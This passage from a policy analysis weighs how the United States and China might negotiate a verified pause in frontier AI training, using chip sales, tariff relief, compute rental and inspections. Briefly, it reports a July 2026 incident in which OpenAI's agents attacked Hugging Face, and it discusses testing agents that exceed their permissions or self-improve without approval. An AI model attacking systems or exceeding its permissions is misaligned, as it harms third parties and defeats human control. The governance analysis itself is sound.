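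In McGuire's proposed bargain, too, the United States would offer its own restraint, and pressure would serve only to increase what Beijing would give in return. He keeps export controls out of the talks, so China could not end the pressure by signing an agreement. Amodei's plan has the same weakness.

He also writes that no agreement could be verified now, but relies on American models to detect cheating later. He does not explain how those models would find a hidden training run. In the meantime, China might respond to falling behind by racing, as the laggard does in Roussel and colleagues' model while the leader pauses.

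### Offering chips

A chip deal would give China something it lacks and American companies want to sell. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* calls the chip shortage the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia and other opponents of tighter controls also argue that sales keep China dependent on American compute. If they are right, Washington could get a slowdown in return for chip sales that also serve its own interests.

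Beijing's behavior supports this case less strongly. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides did not discuss chip controls at the May summit. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concludes that Beijing no longer treats relaxing the controls as a top priority.

Washington has also given China some of the chip access it could have traded for a slowdown. The Carnegie Endowment observed in December 2025 that Trump had apparently received nothing from China for approving H200 sales, six weeks after he had secured the trade truce without offering any chips. China would now expect something better for a slowdown, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

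Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint because smugglers get around the controls, better algorithms reduce the need for hardware, and countries increasingly benefit from spreading AI through their economies instead of building the largest model. It cites DeepSeek, which made a competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals.

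Smuggling weakens a threat to withhold chips, although Washington has tightened enforcement. In November 2026 it restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying compute to Chinese customers, and to six other Southeast Asian entities. The argument that better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips is weaker than it looks. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that researchers with little compute have no obvious advantage in finding efficient methods, because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments. ChinaTalk attributes much of China's progress to following American work closely. If that is right, DeepSeek's success does not show that chips have stopped mattering.

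The growing use of AI across the economy could make chips a more attractive reward for China, because companies need them to serve customers. Access to advanced models could also serve as a reward. Chatham House proposes adding limits on large training runs, on who may query advanced models and on who may use them through the cloud. Washington could relax the limits on queries and cloud use step by step as China complied, and restore them the same day if China cheated.

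### How to pay in chips without adding to the danger

Rewarding China with chips would increase the compute that the agreement is supposed to limit. Three million H200s would increase China's compute by 70 to 90 percent. If that increase lasted, it would cut the American lead by two and a half to three months, at 3.25 months for each doubling of compute. One million H200s would cut the lead by about one month. Either sale would also shorten the response time in Gan's model.

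Negotiators could count the new chips against a cap on China's total, but that would make the reward less valuable. Suppose the cap let China add 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year, about what its factories produce. Every imported chip would then displace a Chinese one. China would gain better software and efficiency but no extra compute, and Huawei would lose sales. A stricter cap therefore makes chips a weaker reward, unless it limits electricity, which would give China a reason to want more efficient chips.

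One solution is to offer China compute for serving customers. The agreement could cap the chips that laboratories use for training and research, but let China rent others only to run finished models. Inspectors would keep the rented chips in small groups with external links too slow for large-scale training. The rented chips would help Chinese AI companies' revenue more than their research.

The chips would sit in data centres outside China. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times column, argues that Chinese use of offshore data centres helped Washington by drawing business away from Chinese chip factories and possibly letting American officials see the data going in and out. An agreement could turn that possible access into a right to inspect.

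Chips sold into China would need more monitoring. The testing and volume limits in the H200 rule give officials a basis for counting them. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify where their chips are. But Beijing distrusts such checks and may reject chips with the features that make them safe for Washington to sell. Esposito and Sergi mention friction over Nvidia's ability to track its hardware.

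Separating service from research will also become harder. When AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a data centre running thousands of copies of a finished model could be using them to design the next one. Inspectors would then need to check what the models are working on, which is far more intrusive than measuring the links between chips. This kind of reward will therefore become riskier as recursive self-improvement advances.

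Congress could also block a deal that offers China advanced chips. Esposito and Sergi describe the AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee advanced in January 2026. The act would give both chambers 30 days to review and possibly block licences for advanced chips, and would ban licences for chips more powerful than the H200. If it became law, a president could not promise Blackwell chips to Beijing unless Congress changed the law first.

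### Offering restraint

The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing's greatest fear is an uncontrolled American model. If so, Beijing should value a verified American slowdown more than concessions on chips or tariffs. McGuire favors a very different strategy, but he also expects that limits on American AI are what will eventually interest Beijing.

The main objection is that the United States would give away its lead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Chinese labs would catch up within that time if they kept their pace while American labs stopped.

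ChinaTalk disputes the assumption that Chinese laboratories would keep their speed if American progress slowed. They learn from the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have tested, and buy training data a few months later at lower prices, so a slowdown would leave them less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. It concludes that limits on American compute or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. By the 3.25-month rule, American laboratories that halved their compute would lose about three months of that lead.

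In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) also thinks the objection is wrong about China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

Better security at American companies complicates ChinaTalk's argument. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards last, China should fall further behind while American companies advance. But Chinese laboratories would also rely less on American models, so an American pause would slow them less.

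ChinaTalk also considers a milder policy, in which American companies keep building new models but wait longer to release them. China would have fewer recent models to learn from, so the United States could keep or even extend its lead. Release delays would appeal much more to Washington than to Beijing, because American companies would keep developing capabilities that Beijing couldn't see. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make mutual pacing harder to sustain. To count as restraint in a negotiation, a delay would have to cover use inside the company, as Amodei's proposed waiting period does.

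If ChinaTalk is right that the United States can slow down alone and keep its lead, Beijing may expect to get American restraint without signing anything. American negotiators would have more to offer if Washington required safety measures at home whatever China did, but made any longer pause depend on an agreement.

Beijing may not believe the offer. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." His suspicion is reasonable while Washington tightens chip controls and rejects a pause. Letting inspectors into an American data centre before asking to inspect a Chinese one would address that suspicion better than more speeches about pacing.

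### Proposals for the first exchange

The Center for American Progress offers a way to begin without a threat or a large reward. In September 2026 it proposed five outcomes for the coming US–China talks. The first, an emergency line for AI incidents, resembles the channel the two governments set up that month. The other four were a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents.

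A definition of genuine threats would add most to a slowdown agreement. Beijing asked to separate such threats from technological competition, and the Center for American Progress proposes starting with a narrow definition and widening it over time. If the agreement named specific capabilities, inspectors would know what to look for. Negotiating that list would also be an easy way to test China's willingness, because a government that only wanted to prolong the talks would avoid precise terms.

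Publishing safety research requires less trust. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States could gain even if China published nothing, because Chinese laboratories could use American methods to keep their own models under control. But some of those methods also make models more useful, so the governments would have to decide what counts as safety research.

Under the same proposal, the talks would open with a technical briefing on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Helen Toner of Georgetown University calls the attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. A frank account might give Chinese officials some of the shared experience that McGuire thinks only a crisis can provide. But they might instead conclude that they need equally capable agents.

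The China Focus essay proposes that the two countries' engineers agree on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities before their governments decide what to do about the results, as aviation engineers did with safety. Engineers from both countries already draft standards in SC 42, a joint committee of two international standards bodies. The tests would enforce bans on AI systems improving themselves without human approval, helping design weapons of mass destruction, or carrying out cyberattacks on their own.

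A laboratory could get around such a standard by keeping its strongest model away from the testers, although the essay claims that no company could evade it as exporters evaded tariffs. The ban on unapproved self-improvement would also not slow anything if managers approved every request. Still, a shared test would give a later agreement a common unit of measurement, which the US–China missile dispute of the 1990s lacked at first.

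The two countries may already agree on one place to start. The Global Times commentary on "hegemonic preservation" proposes joint arrangements for reporting incidents and for testing AI agents that exceed their permissions, which is the behavior the Hugging Face briefing would describe. Starting small also suits the current diplomacy. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group says both governments may want to begin with something easy, such as farm trade, and build trust from there.

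### A sample package

The following illustrative package combines these ideas. No government has proposed it. It assumes that both sides sign in April 2027 and that the limits on training last one year, ending almost four months before Trump leaves office.

| Period | China | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | Shares incident reports and keeps its minerals bans suspended | Briefs China on the July attack and adds no chip controls | Joins the work on test standards |
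| Months 4–6 | Declares its AI chips and opens one data centre | Declares its AI chips and opens one data centre first | Prepares tariff cuts |
| Months 7–18 | Pauses frontier training | Pauses frontier training, cuts tariffs and licenses rented compute | Cuts tariffs |

The first exchange would produce a shared definition of a serious threat and one joint test for AI agents within three months. The promise of no new chip controls would meet what Garcia Herrero considers China's most urgent need. It would expire after six months, so Beijing could not keep it just by continuing to talk.

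Inspectors would then run a verification trial, counting chips at one site in each country and re-running a sample of the computing done there. Washington would have to promise not to penalise China for declaring smuggled chips. If the trial failed, neither side would yet have slowed its laboratories or received any tariff relief.

**Limits on training.** From month 7, neither country's laboratories would train a model more capable than the best their country had already built. New data centres could serve customers but not add to research. As an exception, China could increase its research compute by 40 percent over the year, which would reduce the American advantage from about 7:1 to 5:1.

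That exception uses up most of the margin in Gan's model. With China's current share of compute, a secret Chinese programme would need roughly eight months to catch up. A 40 percent increase in research compute would make its research about 18 percent faster and shorten that time to around seven months, just above Gan's minimum of 6.9.

A single ceiling for both countries would be fairer, because China could catch up before it had to stop. But the American lead gives the United States time to respond if China cheats. China has no such protection, because an American laboratory that cheated would start ahead. China would therefore need especially close inspection of American sites, and could reasonably ask for it to begin before Chinese laboratories stopped.

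Every three months, Washington would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 2.5 percentage points and license another 250,000 H100-equivalents of rented compute for serving customers. After four rounds, the tariff cuts would total 10 points, worth 0.3 to 0.6 percent of Chinese output a year. The licensed compute would total one million H100-equivalents and would replace more than half of what China could lose if Washington cut off all of China's rented capacity. The EU would lower tariffs on agreed goods on the same schedule. European tariff cuts don't depend on American banks or technology, so if the US left the agreement, they could survive better than Europe's promises to Iran did.

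**Automatic return.** The tariff cuts would last 90 days at a time and end unless inspectors confirmed compliance, so a government that wanted to ignore a breach would have to act to keep the relief in place. The response would depend on the breach:

- If a declaration was late or incomplete, the next round of relief would wait.
- If inspectors found unexplained computing large enough for a forbidden training run, or could not enter a site for two weeks, rented access would stop immediately. The tariff cuts would end when their 90 days ran out.
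- If they confirmed a forbidden run, all penalties would return and the other country could restart training at once. Waiting for the tariffs would be too slow, since even a two-month delay greatly shortens the period of possible cooperation in Gan's model.

The same rules would bind Washington. If an American lab broke the limit, China could restart training and bring back its minerals bans. If Washington let the tariff relief end without a finding that China had cheated, China's limits would end too. These terms would assure Beijing that complying protects it. Washington could still change a tariff in a dispute over cars or steel, but it would have to replace the lost relief with something of equal value.

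### Where each strategy would fail in practice

The threat to restore tariffs is weakest after a breach. China could respond by withholding magnets, which the United States cannot replace before about 2028, even for essential users. American officials might then dispute the inspectors' findings to avoid a confrontation, as the Clinton administration avoided a formal finding on Chinese missile sales. Automatic penalties make this harder, but a president could still suspend them. Stockpiling magnets during the first six months would make the threat more credible, although Beijing could see the stockpile growing and slow its magnet exports.

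The offer of rented compute could fail if Congress blocked the licences, or if Beijing decided that chips it could not control were not worth slowing its laboratories for. Negotiators could instead offer a larger tariff cut, which is easier to monitor but may matter less to Chinese AI companies. If Beijing insisted on owning advanced chips, the extra computing power could make the response time too short for Gan's monitoring to work.

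American restraint would fail if either government stopped believing in it. If a single American company kept training in secret, Beijing would have grounds to leave the agreement, so Washington would have to police its industry closely enough to prevent that. The agreement also ends after a year. If laboratories expected a race in October 2028, they would spend the pause preparing for it, and each government would watch the other's preparations for signs of cheating. The two governments would therefore have to start negotiating an extension early in the pause, which would end a month before an American presidential election.
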